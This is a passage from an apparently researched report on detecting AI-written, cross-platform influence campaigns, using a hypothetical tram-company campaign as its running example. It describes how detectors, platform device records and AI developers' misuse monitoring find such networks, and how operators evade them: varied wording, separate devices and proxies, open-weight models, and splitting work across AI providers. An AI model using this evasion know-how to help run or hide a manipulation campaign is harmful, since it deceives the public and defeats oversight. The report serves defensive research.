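For predictions three days ahead, the narrative method had an AUC of 0.88, or 0.94 when it also used the history of how stories had moved between platforms. Comparing links had an AUC of 0.50, and comparing text had 0.61. In a rerun of the 2024 data in date order, the system picked out a story on Telegram on 2 September that falsely claimed Haitian immigrants were eating pets in Springfield, Ohio. It predicted that the story would reach X within three days, and the story began circulating there on 5 September.

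Reducing posts to claims should also undo much of the rewording that makes AI-written campaigns hard to detect. If forty accounts say in different words that the tram will block the road to the hospital, they are still making the same claim. The tram firm could respond by giving its accounts different complaints, such as hospital access, parking and noise. The system groups posts quite narrowly, so these complaints would probably become separate narratives.

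The method also can't distinguish a firm's accounts from those of real opponents of the tram. Gerard and colleagues write that their data cannot show whether accounts are coordinated or just have similar politics or saw the same news. The problem is worst for campaigns about a single local issue. It is unusual for two accounts to share twenty obscure narratives, but accounts that both complain about the tram may simply belong to people in the same city.

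### Images, language and rhythm

Shared pictures can connect accounts that post no links. The Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi, for example, used the same cartoons on several platforms. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) describes a way to match pictures despite cropping or watermarks. The method compares images much as text-similarity detection compares posts, and counts near-matches as one image. After filtering, the data contained a few hundred shared web addresses but tens of thousands of shared images. The study covered only X, but the same method could in principle compare pictures across platforms. An operator can avoid a match by generating a new picture for every account.

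*Detecting Coordinated Behaviour on Video-First Platforms* (2025) notes that only a handful of studies cover several platforms and that researchers have largely not explored combining text, images and other material.

Mannocci and colleagues describe two further methods that don't rely on shared addresses. One helps find unknown coordinated accounts on one platform by comparing their behaviour over time with that of known coordinated accounts on another. The other traces hate attacks on YouTube videos to the Reddit or 4chan communities that organised them, using the language of the comments. Both need known examples to learn from, and the second would be less useful if a model had written the comments in a neutral style.

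The third claim is wrong if taken literally, because several methods compare material across platforms without using links. It is more accurate as a description of what investigators usually do. Most of the evidence for the methods that work best without links comes from tests on a single platform or on a different task, such as predicting where a story will spread. None of the studies described here tested a detector on a known network that was active on several platforms and posted no links.

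Such a test is lacking because public collections of known operations usually cover a single platform, and researchers are losing access to the data they would need to build better ones. They could instead insert an invented campaign into real data from two platforms, as TeleTwin did with Telegram, and run each detector with and without the links.

### Four versions of the tram campaign

The tram firm could organise its campaign in several ways, and each would leave different evidence.

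| Campaign | Detector most likely to find it | Why | Methods with nothing to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| One platform: forty accounts reshare the nurse's posts | Co-reshare detection | Few other people reshare the same posts | Cross-platform detection; co-link detection if the posts contain no addresses |
| One platform: thirty accounts write varied replies | Comparison of replies under the same post, or of the accounts' behaviour over time | The replies make similar points, and the accounts may follow similar routines | Co-reshare and co-link detection |
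| Several platforms: one narrative and no links | Narrative comparison, supported by images and timing | The same claims appear on each platform in different words | Co-link detection |
| Several platforms: the same unusual links | Cross-platform co-link detection | The addresses are identical everywhere | Co-reshare detection between platforms |

The second campaign becomes harder to find if the accounts reply to different people, as the yard-sign network did. The fourth could also go undetected if each account posts only a few links, or if they all link to a newspaper article that many people in the city have already shared.

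The argument about AI-written networks mainly concerns the third campaign, and whether that campaign can be detected depends on what its accounts do within each platform. If the firm's X accounts reshare one another and its Telegram channels forward one another's messages, co-reshare detection could find each group separately. The investigator would then have two small groups to compare by hand, which is much easier than comparing every account on X with every channel on Telegram. Both groups would be attacking the same tram line, perhaps with the same invented incident. That would give the investigator a good reason to look for shared pictures, matching working hours or similar invented biographies, though it wouldn't prove that one firm ran both groups.

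If the firm's accounts write original posts instead, even this method may fail. The accounts would have no links or reshares in common, so the investigator would have to rely on similarities in meaning, which can also appear among real residents' posts. In this campaign, avoiding reshares would hide the network as much as avoiding links.

Using several detectors at once makes coordinated accounts harder to miss, but combining the results into a single network gives those accounts a way to hide. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* warns that they can obscure their real group by also coordinating at random with outsiders. The tram firm's accounts might, for example, reshare popular football posts to create ties with thousands of fans. Keeping links, reshares and replies as separate layers would make it easier to see that the accounts match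 the fans only in reshares but match each other in several layers.

### What an empty result means

A co-link detector is designed to find accounts that post the same web addresses, so it fails when it misses them. The method of Cinus and colleagues often fails in this way. It found only about a tenth of the accounts in known operations, which they accepted in order to make few false accusations. A co-link detector also can't find networks that post no links, but that is a limit of its design. A platform may therefore have coordinated networks even when the detector finds none.

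Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a network is active on a platform, and that the detector never raises a false alarm. If the detector would find an active network half the time, an empty result lowers the probability to 33%. If it would find one only 10% of the time, the probability falls to 47%. If the detector compares only links and the network posts none, the probability stays at 50%, however much data the investigator has collected.

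Cinus and colleagues flagged only 25 accounts on Facebook, against 764 on X, and few of the 25 had any connection to the other platforms. These results do not show that Facebook largely stayed out of the coordinated campaigns of 2024. The average Facebook account in the data had published fewer than eight posts, so many accounts probably could not have reached the minimum of ten different addresses. The data also covered only public pages and groups, and the researchers did not compare the text of Facebook posts with text from X or Telegram.

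The results show only that, among 6,137 public pages and groups that posted about the election in May and June 2024, nine shared enough of the same web addresses to stand out, and 16 others published nearly identical text because they belonged to the same news network.

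## Who else could see a campaign without links

The detectors described so far mostly come from outside researchers, who work with posts that anyone can read. A platform's own investigators can also look up the phone number or email address behind an account, the device and network address it uses, and its login times. None of these records depends on what the account posts. If the tram firm runs its 200 accounts from five phones, the platform can connect the accounts even if they never post a link or reshare the same complaint.

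The fourth claim, that cross-platform detection would miss such networks, is therefore too strong if it includes detection by platforms' own investigators as well as by published methods.

### Sign-ups, devices and logins

Two scam networks in Meta's August 2026 threat report show how these records work. One had more than 500,000 accounts and pages and used AI-generated posts to find targets for gift-card fraud. Its accounts seemed to come from many countries, but a few devices connected to a disproportionately large number of the accounts. Meta traced the core of the network to people in Nigeria.

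The other network consisted of about 575,000 accounts, created mostly in Pakistan by a script that ran in bursts. Most were dormant, so a detector that compares posts, reshares or replies would have had almost nothing to compare. Meta found them partly through signals from registration and partly through their names, which were Hindi names apparently generated by software that a native speaker would be very unlikely to use. Meta thinks someone was storing the accounts until they were old enough to look established.

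A market in old accounts would make account age a weaker clue for outside researchers. In Pote and colleagues' study of coordinated replies, the operations' accounts were much younger than those of ordinary repliers. The tram firm could hide this difference by buying accounts several years old.

Platforms also record likes, which none of the detectors described earlier used. In 2024, X stopped letting other users see who had liked a post, but the company can still check whether the same forty accounts like every complaint about the tram.

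Meta says investigators identified influence operations through the same kinds of evidence, namely behaviour, technical indicators and connections between accounts. It found some use of generative AI in every such network in its report. One commercial operation in Israel had 1,044 Instagram accounts and 215 Facebook accounts. Some of these automatically posted AI-written comments under the posts of the network's main accounts, an arrangement the operators called "Mother-Child". These replies amplified posts within a platform, although the operation also had its own websites.

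### How operators hide the connections

An Iranian network in the same report resembles the tram firm's. Its operators invented researchers, nurses and women's rights advocates to reach people in Nigeria, South Africa and other African countries. They posted in local activist groups and had fake accounts comment on the network's posts to make them look popular. They used clean devices and connected through proxy servers, so the platform saw the servers' addresses instead of theirs.

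A second Iranian network, aimed mainly at Azerbaijan, assigned separate operators and devices to each of its media brands and kept accounts in reserve. A Russian network registered its accounts with phone numbers that matched where its invented people supposedly lived.

Meta found all three networks anyway, and argues that signals of this kind are "difficult to mask entirely, even with AI". This is plausible because a language model can supply the text for 200 accounts but not 200 phones and SIM cards. However, the report covers only networks that Meta found, so it can't show how many escaped detection. Meta also rarely explains which signal exposed which network.

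Accounts can share a device or network address for innocent reasons. Families share tablets, libraries lend out computers, and a mobile company may route many customers through one address. These records are therefore most useful in combination with what the accounts post. Suppose a comparison of narratives flags 100 accounts that complain about the tram, and ten of them belong to the firm. If nine of those ten share a device with another flagged account, and only two of the 90 residents do, keeping only the accounts that share devices leaves 11, nine of them the firm's. If the firm gives every account its own device, this check finds none of its accounts.

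### Where a platform's records end

Meta can compare accounts on Facebook and Instagram because it owns both, but no single company has the login records for the tram firm's accounts on both X and Telegram. So each company might find the part of the campaign on its own platform without learning about the other.

Investigators often learn about accounts on other platforms. Meta's report has individual case studies of nine networks, six of which were also active on platforms Meta doesn't own. Meta mentions no outside website for three of those six. These three, the two Iranian networks and the Russian one with local phone numbers, are better candidates for a campaign on several platforms without links than most of the networks exposed earlier.

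These cases are still imperfect examples, because Meta does not say whether the posts contained links or how it connected accounts on its platforms to those elsewhere. Where it describes the networks' use of AI, it mentions images and videos, so a language model may not have written their posts. But the cases show that investigators can find a network's accounts on several platforms without publishing, or perhaps using, a cross-platform detector.

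### Who still publishes threat reports

Outsiders can learn about these internal findings only if companies publish them. Meta published reports quarterly until May 2025 and then none until December, according to its own list. It now reports twice a year, most recently in March and August 2026. It also posts some technical indicators from its cases to GitHub, a site for sharing code and data.

Google still reports quarterly. Its *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) lists, for example, 5,090 YouTube channels that it removed in May for involvement in a network linked to China. Entries usually give the number of channels, their languages and the side they supported. They don't cover how Google found the channels or whether the channels reshared one another's videos.

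In September 2025, TikTok referred to monthly disclosures of covert influence operations (TikTok, 2025), and it counted more than 50 that it had disrupted in 2024. It still files reports under the EU's code on disinformation. In its *Report March 2026* (2026), the company says that it took down more than 98% of the videos it removed for breaking its integrity and authenticity rules before anyone reported them. That percentage covers only videos TikTok removed, so it doesn't show how many it missed.

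X does not appear to publish a comparable regular report, and its August 2026 announcement about a suspected bot farm included very little data. Much of the detection research described earlier depended on posts from removed accounts, which Twitter used to release. A count of removed channels can't replace those posts, because researchers need to know what each account posted, reshared and answered.

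### What outside researchers can obtain

Researchers have also lost much of their direct access to social media data. Twitter withdrew its free interface for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). In September 2026, a British expert taskforce concluded that researchers still face significant barriers (Gardener, 2026, *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*).

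Meta replaced CrowdTangle with the Meta Content Library, which approved researchers can search in a controlled environment. It covers public posts and comments but has left out ordinary profiles with small followings, which would include the tram firm's new accounts. X sells access to its data, which can be expensive for a study that needs millions of posts.

In the EU, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some data from the largest platforms. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe two kinds of access. Researchers at universities and non-profit organisations can ask a platform directly for data that is already public. Researchers at research institutions can also apply to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, for data that isn't public.

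| Source | Reshares | Replies | Removed accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdTangle, until 2024 | By the pages and groups it tracked | Number of comments, not their text | No |
| Meta Content Library | By the public accounts it covers | Public comments | No |
| X's paid interface | Yes | Yes | No |
| Public data under Article 40 | If anyone can see them | If anyone can see them | No |
| Non-public data under Article 40 | On application | On application | On application, if the platform kept the data |

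The last row is the most promising because it could include device records and the platform's own notes on suspicious accounts. Researchers have been able to apply for access since 29 October 2025. Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

Coordinators had approved no applications by mid-September, according to a talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, which Bruns (2026) summarised on 16 September in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*. Coordinators normally have 80 working days to decide, so the deadline for an application made in mid-May would have passed at about that time. However, they can extend the deadline, and they often send applicants several rounds of questions.

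The procedure is particularly awkward for cross-platform research. Weller said that researchers must apply separately for each platform. Each approval can also require them to work inside a secure system, sometimes one run by the platform, without receiving a copy of the data. A researcher who could study X's records only on X's system and Facebook's only on Meta's could not combine the two sets of accounts in one table. A system run by a third party could solve this if both approvals allowed it.

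Platforms and researchers also disagree about what counts as data. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, points out that the law never defines the word, and argues that platforms interpret it narrowly, as aggregated and predefined datasets. A daily total of reshares, for example, would be useless for co-reshare detection, which requires a record of which account reshared which post.

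Even public data has been hard to get. The European Commission reached preliminary findings that X, Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access to it, and has since fined X. Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish regulator that handles most of the large platforms, tells applicants on its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* page to check first whether public data would meet their needs. It probably would for most studies of reshares and replies, if the platforms supplied it in full, but not for studies that need device records.

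Outsiders can still find some networks with the data they have. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) describes at least 25 apparently coordinated accounts that spread AI-generated videos against Moldova's president and ruling party. The accounts promoted protests on 25 March that never took place. Investigators could connect these accounts through their posts, but a network with more varied content would be harder to find this way.

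### What AI developers see

An AI developer may be the only company that sees all parts of a campaign. If the tram firm uses one customer account to request complaints for both X and Telegram, the developer has both sets of text before anyone posts them. It can connect them through the account, without a shared link, image or phone number.

The developer can also see instructions that never become public, while a platform sees the resulting accounts but not the plan for running them. The operators of the campaign against American data centres asked ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese for posts by supposed Americans. OpenAI reports that they also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. They had ChatGPT edit work reports that discussed backup accounts and ways to keep Facebook from noticing coordination.

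Developers have too many conversations to read individually. Anthropic used automated summaries, classifiers that check requests and answers for signs of misuse, and Clio, a system that finds patterns across many conversations. With records of Claude's decisions for the 2025 influence service, Anthropic could connect accounts on X and Facebook that never posted similar text.

A request for forty complaints doesn't prove that anyone published them, so investigators still have to look for the text on social media. They may also find accounts there that the developer's records don't cover, such as the ones that only reposted and quoted material for Tech and Tariffs. X had apparently suspended those accounts independently of OpenAI's assessment, which suggests that both companies had noticed the network.

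None of this evidence is available when an operator runs an open-weight model on its own computers. OpenAI writes that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises Chinese models of this kind, although the two groups in its June 2026 report used ChatGPT. An operator can also split the work between several AI companies, so that each sees only part of it.

European researchers may eventually be able to request some of OpenAI's data. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that the EU designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, so Article 40 now applies to it. It isn't clear whether regulators would approve access to conversations, which can be far more personal than public posts.

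### Sharing evidence between companies

Companies already share tips with each other. Meta found the network behind the International Burke Institute after OpenAI shared information about it, and Google credits Meta with a lead about two Hungarian-language websites. These exchanges depend on someone at one company noticing a case and deciding to tell another.

Companies share evidence about scams more systematically, but much of that evidence is also links. Meta sends blocked web addresses to the Global Signal Exchange and the FIRE programme so that other companies can block them too. A campaign that posts no links would give these systems no addresses to share.

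Without shared links, other identifiers could still connect the accounts. Meta found a network of more than 2,000 accounts using email addresses connected to fraud, which it received from an American centre that coordinates elder fraud cases. In the tram case, a phone number that the firm had used on both X and Telegram would connect the two groups as directly as a shared web address. The firm could prevent this by using different numbers on each platform, but it would then have to buy and manage more of them.

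Companies could compare their customer lists without showing them to each other. They could convert phone numbers into codes with the same one-way function and compare only the codes. This protects the numbers poorly, because someone could run every possible number through the function and look for matches. A safer technique, private set intersection, lets two companies learn which entries their lists have in common and little else.

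*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* proposes a broader arrangement, an "AI Influence Observatory", in which a network of academic groups, non-governmental organisations and international institutions would agree on common standards of evidence. Approved researchers could analyse narrowly defined, privacy-protecting data in secure environments. Journalists, civil society groups and whistleblowers would also contribute evidence. An impartial international body would investigate severe cross-border cases and publish verified reports, which regulators could use when deciding on penalties.

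The observatory would address a gap, since nobody outside the companies can currently examine a campaign's accounts on two platforms together. But the proposal doesn't specify what data the observatory would receive, and its list of members doesn't include platforms or AI developers. Without phone numbers, device records or removed accounts, the observatory would have little data that researchers don't already have.

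It would also probably work too slowly to stop the tram campaign before the council votes. Its verified reports would be more useful afterwards. If they included the posts, replies and reshares of removed accounts from at least two platforms, researchers could finally test whether detectors find a known network without links.

### Privacy, cost and real movements

Connecting accounts across platforms can harm people who have good reasons to keep them separate. A dissident might post under a false name on one service and a real name on another, using the same phone number for both. A system built to expose the tram firm would also expose the dissident. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* makes the related point that real-name rules could endanger activists and whistleblowers.

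European law also limits such comparisons. EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), from the EU's data protection board, describe keeping personal data collection to a minimum as one way to reduce the risks that large platforms create. They also say that a formal privacy assessment is likely to be mandatory where a platform identifies such risks. Companies could intrude less by comparing only accounts that a detector had already flagged and deleting everything that doesn't match.

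The burden would fall unevenly. Meta has specialist investigators, whereas a small platform may have nobody to follow up a tip. Universities that want non-public data under Article 40 must meet information security standards and prepare their own privacy assessments. Platforms may also have little reason to search thoroughly, because fake accounts can inflate the activity figures that bring in revenue. The proposal for the observatory therefore favours legal requirements and financial pressure over voluntary promises, but warns that governments could use badly designed rules against platforms they dislike.

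Shared evidence can also spread mistakes. If X wrongly flags a real residents' association that opposes the tram, and other platforms remove its accounts without checking, the association can no longer post on any of them. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), about one in ten of the company's content removals was a mistake. That figure covers content in general, not accounts removed for coordination, but it is a good reason for companies to check one another's flags before acting on them.

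The proposal acknowledges that software may confuse a swarm with a genuine movement, and that operators could train agents to imitate genuine movements. It recommends that platforms promptly notify people whose accounts they flag for coordinated behaviour and let them challenge errors. Prompt notice would help the residents' association, but the tram firm would also learn which accounts to replace.

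### What each source would recover

Extra evidence matters most for the two kinds of campaign that published detectors struggle to find. One kind sends varied replies to many people on one platform. The other puts original posts on several platforms, and those posts share a narrative but no links.

| Evidence | Varied replies on one platform | Original posts on several platforms | What would defeat it |
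|---|---|---|---|
| Platform's account and device records | Yes, if accounts share devices, numbers or routines | Each platform's part, but not the connection | Separate devices and numbers, proxies |
| Public data | Sometimes, from behaviour over time | Sometimes, from shared narratives or images | Varied content, poor access |
| Non-public data under Article 40 | Possibly | Possibly, with approval for each platform | Delays, narrow datasets |
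| AI developer's records | Yes, if one customer requests the replies | Yes, including the connection | Open-weight models, several AI suppliers |
| Identifiers shared between companies | Little extra help | The connection between the parts | Different numbers and emails on each platform |
| AI Influence Observatory | Afterwards, if members receive the data | Afterwards, if several platforms contribute | Missing or late data |

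An operator has to evade several of these sources at once. Running an open-weight model keeps the tram firm's prompts away from AI developers but doesn't hide that five phones log in to 200 accounts. Buying 200 phones hides that pattern, but not the firm's use of the same email address to register on both platforms. Every precaution takes money or time, and an employee's carelessness can undo it.
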